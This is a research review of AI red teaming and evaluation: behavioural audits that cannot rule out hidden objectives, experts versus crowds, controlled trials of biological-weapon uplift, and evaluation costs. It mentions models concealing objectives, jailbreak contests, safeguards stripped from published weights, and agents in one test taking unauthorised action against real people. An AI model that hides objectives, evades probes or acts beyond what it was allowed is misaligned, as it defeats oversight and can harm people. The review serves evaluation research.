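Red teamers sometimes use requests that are not clearly harmful, and a model that answers them is not necessarily unsafe. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

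### The audit gap

Governments increasingly want evidence about properties that no list of prompts and answers can establish. One example, from Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, is the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as one that never had it. More skilful questioning may expose some hidden objectives, but finding none doesn't show that the model has none.

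Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access that independent evaluators can get. They placed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on a five-level scale of access. At the lowest level, evaluators see only the model's behaviour. The higher levels add, in turn, documentation, partial access to the model's internals, full access to them, and access from within the state. They judged that California's SB-53 requires access that no independent evaluator routinely had. They thought special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful models. Singapore's AI Verify did best, because many of its claims concern things that ordinary tests can measure.

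Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a certain ability. They use the term "fragile assurance" when outsiders cannot repeat the check or when the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, though the claim may still be true.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One technique is the linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe, and that the new evidence could be as fragile as the old. They would therefore combine three kinds of internal evidence, and would begin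 with voluntary trials.

Supporters of behavioural testing reply that regulators accept statistical limits on risk for aircraft and medical devices, so they could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand much better how aircraft and medical devices fail. This distinction is reasonable, but it supports being cautious about the limits rather than ignoring them.

The ratings also call for caution, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They based their view of outside access on agreements from 2024 and 2025. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted embedded evaluators, which may have narrowed the gap at those two companies. But evaluators with access to staff and documents may still be unable to examine a model's internal activity.

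### What a found flaw proves

The main reply to the sceptics is that red teaming can be worth doing without certifying safety. One verified example proves that a flaw exists, even if few people looked for it and their methods were unrepresentative. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude this use from their criticism, because testers who want to discover unknown problems need not measure how common those problems are.

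Kaur's calculations support the distinction between finding a harmful output and failing to find one. If a procedure wrongly confirms a finding only once in 20 times, a confirmed finding multiplies by 20 the odds that the model can produce the harmful output. When the output is rare, a search that finds nothing hardly changes those odds.

Feffer and colleagues also concede that in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. And OpenAI did not need to know how often GPT-4o imitated its users' voices before deciding to prevent it.

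Red teaming can show that a flaw exists, but it takes controlled trials to show whether the flaw matters. Some apparent flaws are not real. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, an automated judge counted answers consisting only of placeholder symbols as successful attacks, until the researchers noticed and filtered them out.

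## Whether experts find flaws that other testers miss

Supporters of expert testing and supporters of crowd testing each believe their testers find flaws that others would miss. None of the exercises in this section compared the two groups on the same model under the same conditions, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. The closest is a challenge in Singapore with separate rounds for experts and the public. The other exercises show which kinds of flaw take specialist knowledge to recognise, and what a fair comparison would need to control.

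### Number, severity and variety

"Finding more" can mean submitting more valid reports, reporting more severe harm, or covering a greater variety of flaws. Suppose a crowd submits 500 valid reports that all show a model repeating one stereotype, while three pharmacists submit four reports, one of which describes a wrong dose that could kill a patient. The crowd has submitted more reports, but the pharmacists have found more severe harm and probably a greater variety of flaws.

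Testers can produce far more successful attacks than different kinds of success, as they did in the contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. The contest covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours, which allows at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour. Participants recorded roughly 62,000 successes, an average of at least 64 for each combination found. Some of these repeats may have exposed different weaknesses, so 968 isn't the number of flaws. The total also covers all participants, so it can't show whether professionals or amateurs found more.

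### Singapore's two rounds

The Singaporean authority IMDA held an expert round and a public online round of its 2024 challenge about five weeks apart. *Stress-testing AI* (2025) gives the dates and number of testers for each round. According to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the online participants had to get models to produce the same kinds of stereotypes about social groups as the experts had.

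| | Expert round | Online round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 experts from nine Asian countries | 308 people from seven of those countries |
| Time | Four hours on 5 November 2024, after a day of training | Open from 9 to 20 December 2024 |
| Result in IMDA's executive summary | 1,335 successful attempts on four models | No separate figure |

The summary gives no separate figure for the online round, so readers can't tell from it which group did better. They can still learn something from the expert round about what the experts contributed.

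The experts came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. According to the University of Tokyo's event report, each country sent five testers and one annotator, who checked the testers' submissions. About 45 people therefore did the testing, and they averaged about 30 successes each, or one every eight minutes.

The testers didn't need much skill at attacking models. IMDA had told them to write as ordinary users would, and 86.1% of the successes took only one message. But they did need to know a country well enough to recognise its stereotypes, such as the idea that people from Shanghai are cunning. Many people who live in China could presumably recognise that one as easily as a sociologist.

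The experts' training probably mattered more before testing began. In online workshops, they decided which kinds of bias were most important in each country. India's delegation added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The public then looked for stereotypes from the experts' list. Even full results from the online round would therefore be weak evidence of whether the public would have thought of different harms.

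The results also depended on the languages the testers spoke. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, although the first two hours of testing were in English only. IMDA sees this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in those languages, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure. Testers from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore reported that harmful answers were easier to get in English. The 69.4% figure is a share of successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often attempts in each language failed.

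The judging was not independent. The annotators belonged to the national delegations competing for prizes, partly because they had to be proficient in both English and the regional language. Annotators who wanted their team to win had a reason to judge generously. Comparing experts with the public would require judges who did not know whose work they were reading.

Many of the expert testers thought that future events should include students and volunteers from a range of disciplines, who would have more time to write careful prompts and analyse the conversations. This suggests that they saw lack of time as a bigger problem than lack of credentials, at least for this task.

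In IMDA's 2026 challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested applications for data leaks, not bias, so it can't provide the missing evidence.

### Clinicians and engineers on medical answers

Medicine is a better test of whether specialists notice what others miss, because a wrong answer can sound reasonable to a patient. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 people, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Working in teams, they wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical tasks, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment.

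The researchers collected 1,504 answers from three versions of ChatGPT and, later, GPT-4o. Six medically trained reviewers judged 303 of these (20.1%) inappropriate. The rate ranged from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. All four versions are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the kinds of mistake still help show who could have caught them.

A careful member of the public could have found some of the flaws without medical training. For a pregnancy dated from 1 September, the model gave a due date of 30 November of the same year. Comparing two answers was enough to reveal others. In write-ups of fictional patients, a model gave a white patient a supportive family but described a Black patient as divorced and living alone.

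Other mistakes were much harder to spot. One answer ruled out a type of heart attack because an early ECG did not show the usual sign, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only on a later one. Another cited three real papers in the right journals, but none supported the advice. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify.

These examples suggest that medical knowledge may matter more for recognising a flaw than for triggering it. A patient could easily have asked about the heart tracing and received the same wrong answer, but would probably not have known that it was wrong. Because the researchers selected the examples for their paper, the examples don't show how many of the 303 inappropriate answers a layperson would have missed.

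The reviewers recorded the type of problem but did not fully rate its severity. They marked 71 answers as unsafe, meaning that following them could cause physical, psychological, emotional or financial harm. This could include anything from a minor expense to a fatal mistake. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study that came closer to measuring severity, using senior clinicians to make assessments that a crowd could not have made reliably. The clinicians reviewed GPT-4's replies to simulated messages from cancer patients and saw a potential for severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one.

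The exercise can't show whether clinicians found more flaws than engineers, because participants worked in teams and the main results are pooled. It also had no separate group of laypeople. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review that covers seven studies that used red teaming, has a similar limitation. It credits teams of clinicians, computer scientists, bioethicists and other specialists with finding weaknesses more comprehensively. That is plausible, but testing it would require a single-profession team to work on the same model for the same amount of time.

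Chang and colleagues also found that results can vary with the model version. For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer version did not. If clinicians had tested one version and laypeople another, the difference between the versions could have been mistaken for a difference in the testers' skill.

### Choosing testers by their results

An organiser can hold an open exercise and then invite the people who did best, instead of hiring people with credentials or accepting whoever turns up.

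Anthropic's first red teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), gave early evidence that members of a crowd differ greatly in skill. Crowdworkers attacked language models in short paid tasks, and some succeeded far more often than others, so the average is a poor guide to what the best of them could do. Reviewers of the conversations also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, so a small difference between experts and a crowd could come from the reviewing.

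*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an open exercise that NIST and Humane Intelligence held in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tested three models online. Their tasks were to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or suggest nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

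Humane Intelligence then chose testers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. They worked in two teams at a three-day security conference in October, testing office software from four providers for six categories of risk. Kennedy and colleagues report that choosing by score produced a group with a wide range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. They argue that public exercises can supply capable testers who also understand the norms of the places where people will use a model.

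This is good evidence that an organiser can recruit a diverse team through an open contest, but Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the winners with a panel of hired specialists, so it doesn't show that the winners would do better. The first round rewarded people for getting models to misbehave on everyday subjects, so a high scorer may know nothing about virology. Some of the 30 were probably lucky.

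It can be unclear who counts as an expert, even in exercises that researchers classify as expert. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a test of Anthropic's defences against universal jailbreaks. Anthropic invited 405 people, not all of whom took part. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers and hobbyists, or full-time "bug-bounty hunters". Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak language models before. In their review of red teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues list this exercise under "domain expert", the same category as the medical exercise, although experience with jailbreaks is adversarial skill rather than domain knowledge.

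### Differences in time, access and instructions

Expert groups and crowds usually work under different conditions, which can affect all three outcomes. If one group reports more flaws than another, its members' knowledge may therefore not be the reason.

Of the 38 exercises with human testers in the review by Feffer and colleagues, the appendix sorts 15 by the testers' expertise. Twelve are under one or both of the headings for experts, and three are under crowdworkers or the general public. None is under both an expert heading and a lay one, which suggests that the two kinds of tester rarely appear together. A direct comparison could still exist among the other 23 exercises or outside the review.

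According to the same appendix, Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers had less than an hour per task, while three of the expert exercises lasted between hours and days and a fourth lasted weeks. Someone with two weeks can return to an odd answer later and try a different approach, whatever their qualifications. Experts don't always get more time, though. In Singapore they had four hours, while the public round was open for 12 days, though that doesn't show how long each participant spent testing.

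Expert panels are usually smaller than crowds. Nine of the 12 expert exercises had fewer than 100 testers, while Ganguli and colleagues' study had between 100 and 999. A larger group tends to find more flaws even if its members are individually no better. To correct for this, a researcher could repeatedly draw random subsets of the crowd, each the same size as the expert panel, and count the flaws each subset found.

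Experts also tend to get access to a model earlier, sometimes with its safeguards removed. An early version may have flaws that the developer fixes before release. An expert who reports such a flaw helps the developer, but a layperson with the same access might have found it too.

The effect of instructions is harder to separate from that of expertise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers often write instructions about a particular field, such as healthcare, because they have recruited people who know it. The specialists then differ from the crowd both in what they know and in what the organiser asked them to look for. In simulations with an AI attacker, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions alone can change success rates, so a difference between the two groups could come from their instructions rather than their expertise.

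Some of the gap may also come from training that anyone could receive. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates helped people without red teaming experience perform better. If templates can close much of the gap, an organiser may need to hire fewer professional red teamers, but a template is unlikely to replace the knowledge needed to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

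*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. On a collection of test scenarios for which human red teamers had written attacks, it had a much higher average success rate than the people did. The paper cautions that this doesn't make it universally better than human red teamers. An average success rate doesn't show whether the model found more varied or more severe flaws than the people did. The problems that Chouldechova and colleagues found in comparisons of success rates can also arise here.

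### How to run a fair comparison

A fair study would start by separating the two meanings of "expert". In medicine, for example, the organiser could recruit four groups:

- clinicians with red teaming experience
- clinicians without it
- red teamers with no medical training
- laypeople with neither

Medical knowledge would be the likely reason if both groups of clinicians did well, but adversarial skill would be more likely if both experienced groups did well.

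All four groups would need the same model version, safeguards, interface, instructions and pay. They would also need the same number of people and the same hours per person. Matching total hours alone would not be enough, because ten people working eight hours each may find different flaws from 80 people working one hour each. The ten would be more likely to find a flaw that appears only late in a long conversation.

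The judges should be specialists, because laypeople could reject a valid finding they didn't understand. They should not know who wrote each report. The organiser would have to remove job titles and other obvious clues, although technical language might still reveal that a clinician wrote it. At least two judges should assess each report, so that readers can see how often judges disagree. Each judge should rate validity and severity separately.

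The judges would need a rule, written before the study, for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. If the model gives one tester a wrong dose for a child and another a wrong dose for an adult, the rule determines whether those count as one flaw or two. Without it, a researcher could make either group look more inventive by defining flaws more broadly or narrowly.

After removing duplicates, the researcher could measure how much the groups' findings overlap. Suppose clinicians find 40 different flaws, laypeople find 60, and 24 appear on both lists. The clinicians find 16 flaws that the laypeople miss, the laypeople find 36 that the clinicians miss, and together they find 76.

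The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. The laypeople found 24 of the 40 flaws that the clinicians found, or 60%. If the 60 flaws the laypeople found were also 60% of all flaws, the total would be 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and neither group would have found 24 of them. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the groups search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will probably find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

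Two panels of clinicians would also produce different lists of flaws, so even 16 flaws found only by clinicians would not prove that medical knowledge made the difference. The study therefore needs at least two panels of each kind. If one panel of clinicians typically misses 16 of the 40 flaws found by another, the laypeople did no worse than a second panel of clinicians would have. If a second panel typically misses only four, the case that clinicians noticed things laypeople could not is much stronger.

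The severity ratings could still change which testers a developer should hire. If the laypeople's 36 extra flaws were mostly clumsy wording and the clinicians' 16 included several dangerous doses, the clinicians would be worth hiring. If the laypeople's flaws included dangerous answers to questions that no clinician thought to ask, the developer would need both groups.

A study comparing experts with laypeople would be feasible for medicine, law or regional languages, where laypeople can test a model without much danger. It would be much harder for biological weapons, and a result from medicine might not apply there.

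## Whether expert warnings hold up in controlled trials

Expert testers have repeatedly warned that general-purpose models could help people make biological weapons, and researchers have since run controlled studies of that danger. These studies measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. Most people already have the internet, so a study needs a control group that uses the internet alone. Researchers should also assign people to the groups at random, because if participants could choose, the most skilled might all pick the model and make it seem more helpful than it was.

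### A warning about published weights

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as terrorists who wanted to obtain a virus from a historical pandemic. Some knew little biology, and others were graduate students in the field. The participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model and could search the web for papers the models suggested.

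One version had its safeguards, and outside developers had retrained the other for about $200 to answer every request. They could do this because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training, which allow anyone who has them to run and alter the model.

The organisers told participants to make their malicious intentions obvious, and 11 of them did so consistently. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the altered version almost always tried to help. In one to three hours, nobody gathered all the information they would have needed, but one person came very close. After trying the altered version themselves, the organisers judged that it could guide someone through the easiest route in half an hour, if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

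They were warning about future models, which they expected to know more and make fewer mistakes. They argued that publishing such a model's weights would let people remove its safeguards, however good, and would spread the ability to obtain biological weapons. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it.

The exercise supports part of this warning well. Participants questioned both versions of the model, and the comparison shows that removing the safeguards made it far more willing to answer. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise doesn't show how far participants would have got with a search engine.

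### The missing control group

Critics soon raised this objection. The essay *Propaganda or Science* examined the biological evidence in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and concluded that none of it supported a ban. In a reply to critics, one of the exercise's authors agreed that a group limited to web search would have made the study much more rigorous. Speaking only for themselves, the author also accepted that the study did not show 2023's open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author still stood by the warning about future models.

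Gopal and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that everything the model revealed was available elsewhere. They argued that models make it quicker to understand a subject and to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act when something looks easy. They did not claim that models supply information nobody could otherwise get.

This is a reasonable point, since people use chatbots every day for things they could look up. But saving time is also a form of uplift, and researchers can only measure it by also timing people who don't have the model.

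### Attack plans with and without a model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND planning exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, two teams had the internet and a language model from summer 2023, and one team had only the internet, for comparison. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on the team's written plan.

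Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements and then gave final scores. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one 3.52. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight teams against four, especially as a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with model access to one scenario. Two of these had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15 teams.

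The third extra team was skilled at getting past safeguards and scored highest. Its score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four specialists marked its plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also suggested that this team succeeded because it read published research carefully, not because of the model. When teams differ this much, a modest effect of the model is very hard to detect.

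One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. It also showed that users' impressions can be unreliable. One team reported getting the information it needed from its model, but its plan scored lowest of the 12 main teams.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked alone. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of the biologists and half of the students GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions from biosecurity specialists, and the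 human graders did not know who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it. For students the difference was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant under the threshold OpenAI used, which was stricter than usual because the researchers had made many comparisons and some would probably look significant by chance. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the 0.88-point difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

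The experts gained more from the model on average than the students did, but either their knowledge or their version of GPT-4 could explain the difference. The experts had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. The trial therefore can't show that models help experts more than beginners.

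Two other findings bear on Gopal and colleagues' argument about speed. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, since each question took people roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it. Its researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous material was easy to find online. This strengthens the case for an internet-only group, because without one researchers would credit the model with information that people could have found quickly without it.

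Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND exercise nor the OpenAI trial was conclusive, and that researchers should use them to design better studies. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND also published, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They assessed newer models than the 2024 exercise did, so their conclusion does not contradict RAND's earlier result, but they did not base it on a comparison with an internet-only group.

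### Beginners in a real laboratory

Both 2024 studies ended with written answers or plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do the practical work. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory near Boston for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions scheduled.

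An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them.

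Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance, which was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have raised its rate to 6.5%, almost equal to the internet group's, and two more would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The blind testing and the public registration of the plan also made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

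### Why a null result is not proof of no uplift

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference, but the study may have been too small to detect a real one. This trial had far fewer successes than its designers had planned for. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, a gap wide enough to detect with about 75 people in each group.

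At the success rate the researchers observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, they would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The ratio between the two success rates was also uncertain, at 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the trial can rule out only very large effects.

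Other results from the trial suggest some benefit from using models. People with models had higher success rates than people without them in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

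Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little on a typical task. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

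People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through several steps. The pattern still suggests that models helped people get started.

### What the experts had predicted

The trial also directly tested expert judgement. In a related study, subject specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, forecast that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people with models and 9 without, but the actual numbers were 4 and 5.

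The forecasters were too optimistic about how many beginners would succeed under either condition. They may have been less wrong about the relative benefit. Their forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just below the upper end (2.35) of the combined analysis's interval for the core sequence. But they also expected models to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, while a rough calculation from the group sizes puts the largest plausible increase at about seven points. That is a large error when estimating how many more people could do dangerous work.

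Expert advice also misled the trial's designers about which tasks would be hard. They had expected cell culture to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Other tasks were much harder than the designers had expected from expert advice and a pilot study. The experts therefore underestimated beginners on at least one task, rather than exaggerating every danger.

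Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who have not relied on a model for a difficult practical task may therefore expect too much of it, possibly including experts who judge a model only by its written answers.

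### Knowledge, plans and practical work

The studies measured different things, as the following table shows, and none of them measured a complete attack.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Comparison | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Information that participants obtained | 17 people, none limited to the internet | On in one version, removed from the other |
| Mouton and colleagues | Quality of a written plan | 8 main teams with a model, 4 without | On |
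| OpenAI | Quality of written answers | 50 people with a model, 50 without | On for students, off for experts |
| Hong and colleagues | Practical success in a laboratory | 77 people with models, 76 without | Safety classifiers off |

A model can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. Even if the model does well on a fixed test such as WMDP, a beginner using it still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand.

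In the laboratory trial, for example, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks, and the participants may not have known enough to notice. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can make better use of a model than a beginner because an expert can spot such errors and ask better follow-up questions.

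This may also explain how Gopal and colleagues got so much from a model that gave their participants incomplete help. They assumed in their half-hour estimate that the user could ignore false information, but the participants wasted considerable time on it. Experts who try a model themselves can learn what it is able to explain, but they are likely to overestimate what a beginner will achieve with it.

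Trials can underestimate the danger too. A real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or more skill with language models than four hours of training provides. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at cell culture, so extra practice might not have helped much. But they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, the organisers made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks.

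### How Anthropic decides whether a model is too dangerous

Developers have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 combined uplift trials with expert red teaming and several tests of biological knowledge and skill. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

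Opus 4 was also one of the models that participants could use in Hong and colleagues' trial. The trial's null result is consistent with Anthropic's caution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, and the trial could not rule it out either, because its interval extends to a ratio of 2.62.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

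In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards it had already used on an earlier model.

The laboratory trial is of limited use for checking the CB-1 judgements because its participants used models from mid-2025. Even GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the end. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also studies beginners, but on computer-based tasks, so it cannot show whether a newer model would help them in a laboratory. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and either many more people or tasks that more beginners can finish.

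The trial provides even less evidence about CB-2, which concerns skilled teams with plenty of resources. A controlled trial of that threshold would need enough leading specialists for two groups and a task that resembles developing a new weapon. It would be expensive, and its results could themselves be dangerous.

Anthropic therefore relies heavily on expert judgement for the CB-2 decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that most of the decision rested on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red teaming. The review estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one specialist's misjudgement could affect the decision, and there is no trial result to reveal the mistake.

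## What expert evaluation costs

Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's external red teaming as "resource intensive" in both staff time and money. They warn that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to use the method effectively on a large scale. They propose turning findings into automated tests where possible, because those are quicker and cheaper to repeat. The announcement OpenAI published with their white paper lists fewer limitations and leaves out both the expense and the harm that the work can do to testers.

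The most obvious cost is the testers' pay. An organiser may also have to recruit and vet them, provide secure access to the model, hire specialists to judge the reports and, for an uplift study, pay a comparison group.

### Fees, hours and prizes

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online safety regulator, reports that no firm had publicly disclosed the full operating cost of a red teaming exercise, though some had shared how many people took part or how long the work lasted. The figures Ofcom collected are several years old.

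| Exercise | Testers | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts | 10 to 40 hours each, over six months | Apparently about $100 an hour |
| Anthropic, early language models | 324 crowdworkers | Eight months in total | $15 to $20 an hour |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 350 people, including an internal team of about 20 | Not given | Not given |
| Google's AI red team | Not disclosed | Typically one and a half to three months | Not given |

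The GPT-4 experts therefore worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, which would have cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the reported rate. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a small charity or university group might not be able to. Crowdworkers cost much less per hour, though Anthropic needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from them. Each person contributed about 120 on average.

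The average prize money per finding can be very low, but it depends on what is counted as a finding. The 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and AISI paid $171,800 for about 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. The contest covered 968 combinations of model and harmful behaviour, so the prize money came to at least $177 for each combination that participants broke. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers paid $7,400 and received 200 flaw reports, an average of $37 per report. None of these averages includes the cost of running the event or judging the entries.

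Companies can also offer a bounty for each valid finding. The social media company Snap did this with the security firm HackerOne, and gave testers an initial list of about a hundred descriptions of images to try to produce. Testers paid this way earn nothing for an unsuccessful search. This saves the company money, but it may never learn which areas people searched without finding anything.

### The work before and after testing

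Ofcom estimated the staff time for a fictional exercise at a large social media service used mainly by children. The service wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and tests whether the chatbot would generate content about eating disorders. The exercise uses 10,000 prompts and takes 12 people a total of 143 working days.

| Phase | Days of work |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
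| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the tests | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

In Ofcom's estimate for a service's first red-teaming exercise, running the tests takes only 38% of the time. The team's specialist in eating disorders works for 33 days, all before or after the tests. If everyone worked eight hours a day at the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid its GPT-4 experts, the exercise would cost about $114,000. Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less, and its estimate excludes the cost of any safeguards the service adds afterwards.

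Recruitment takes ten days in this example, but would probably take longer if testers needed security clearance or rare scientific knowledge. A developer can spread this work over several models by keeping a pool of experts, as OpenAI has done since 2023 with its Red Teaming Network.

Adjudication also takes specialists' time, and each person can do only a limited amount of it well. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Audio and video take longer to review than text, because a single answer may contain several minutes of sound or many images.

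### Computing, secure facilities and new tests

Ofcom left out computing costs because it expected them to be minor for most services. That assumption was reasonable for a chatbot in 2024, but it is much less so for an AI agent that works on a task for hours. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. An evaluator who stops early to save money may therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

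Evaluators also have to pay for secure facilities before testing starts. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described recent security improvements to its evaluations and the work that remained. A large institute can use the same secure environment for many models, while a small group might have to build one for a single study.

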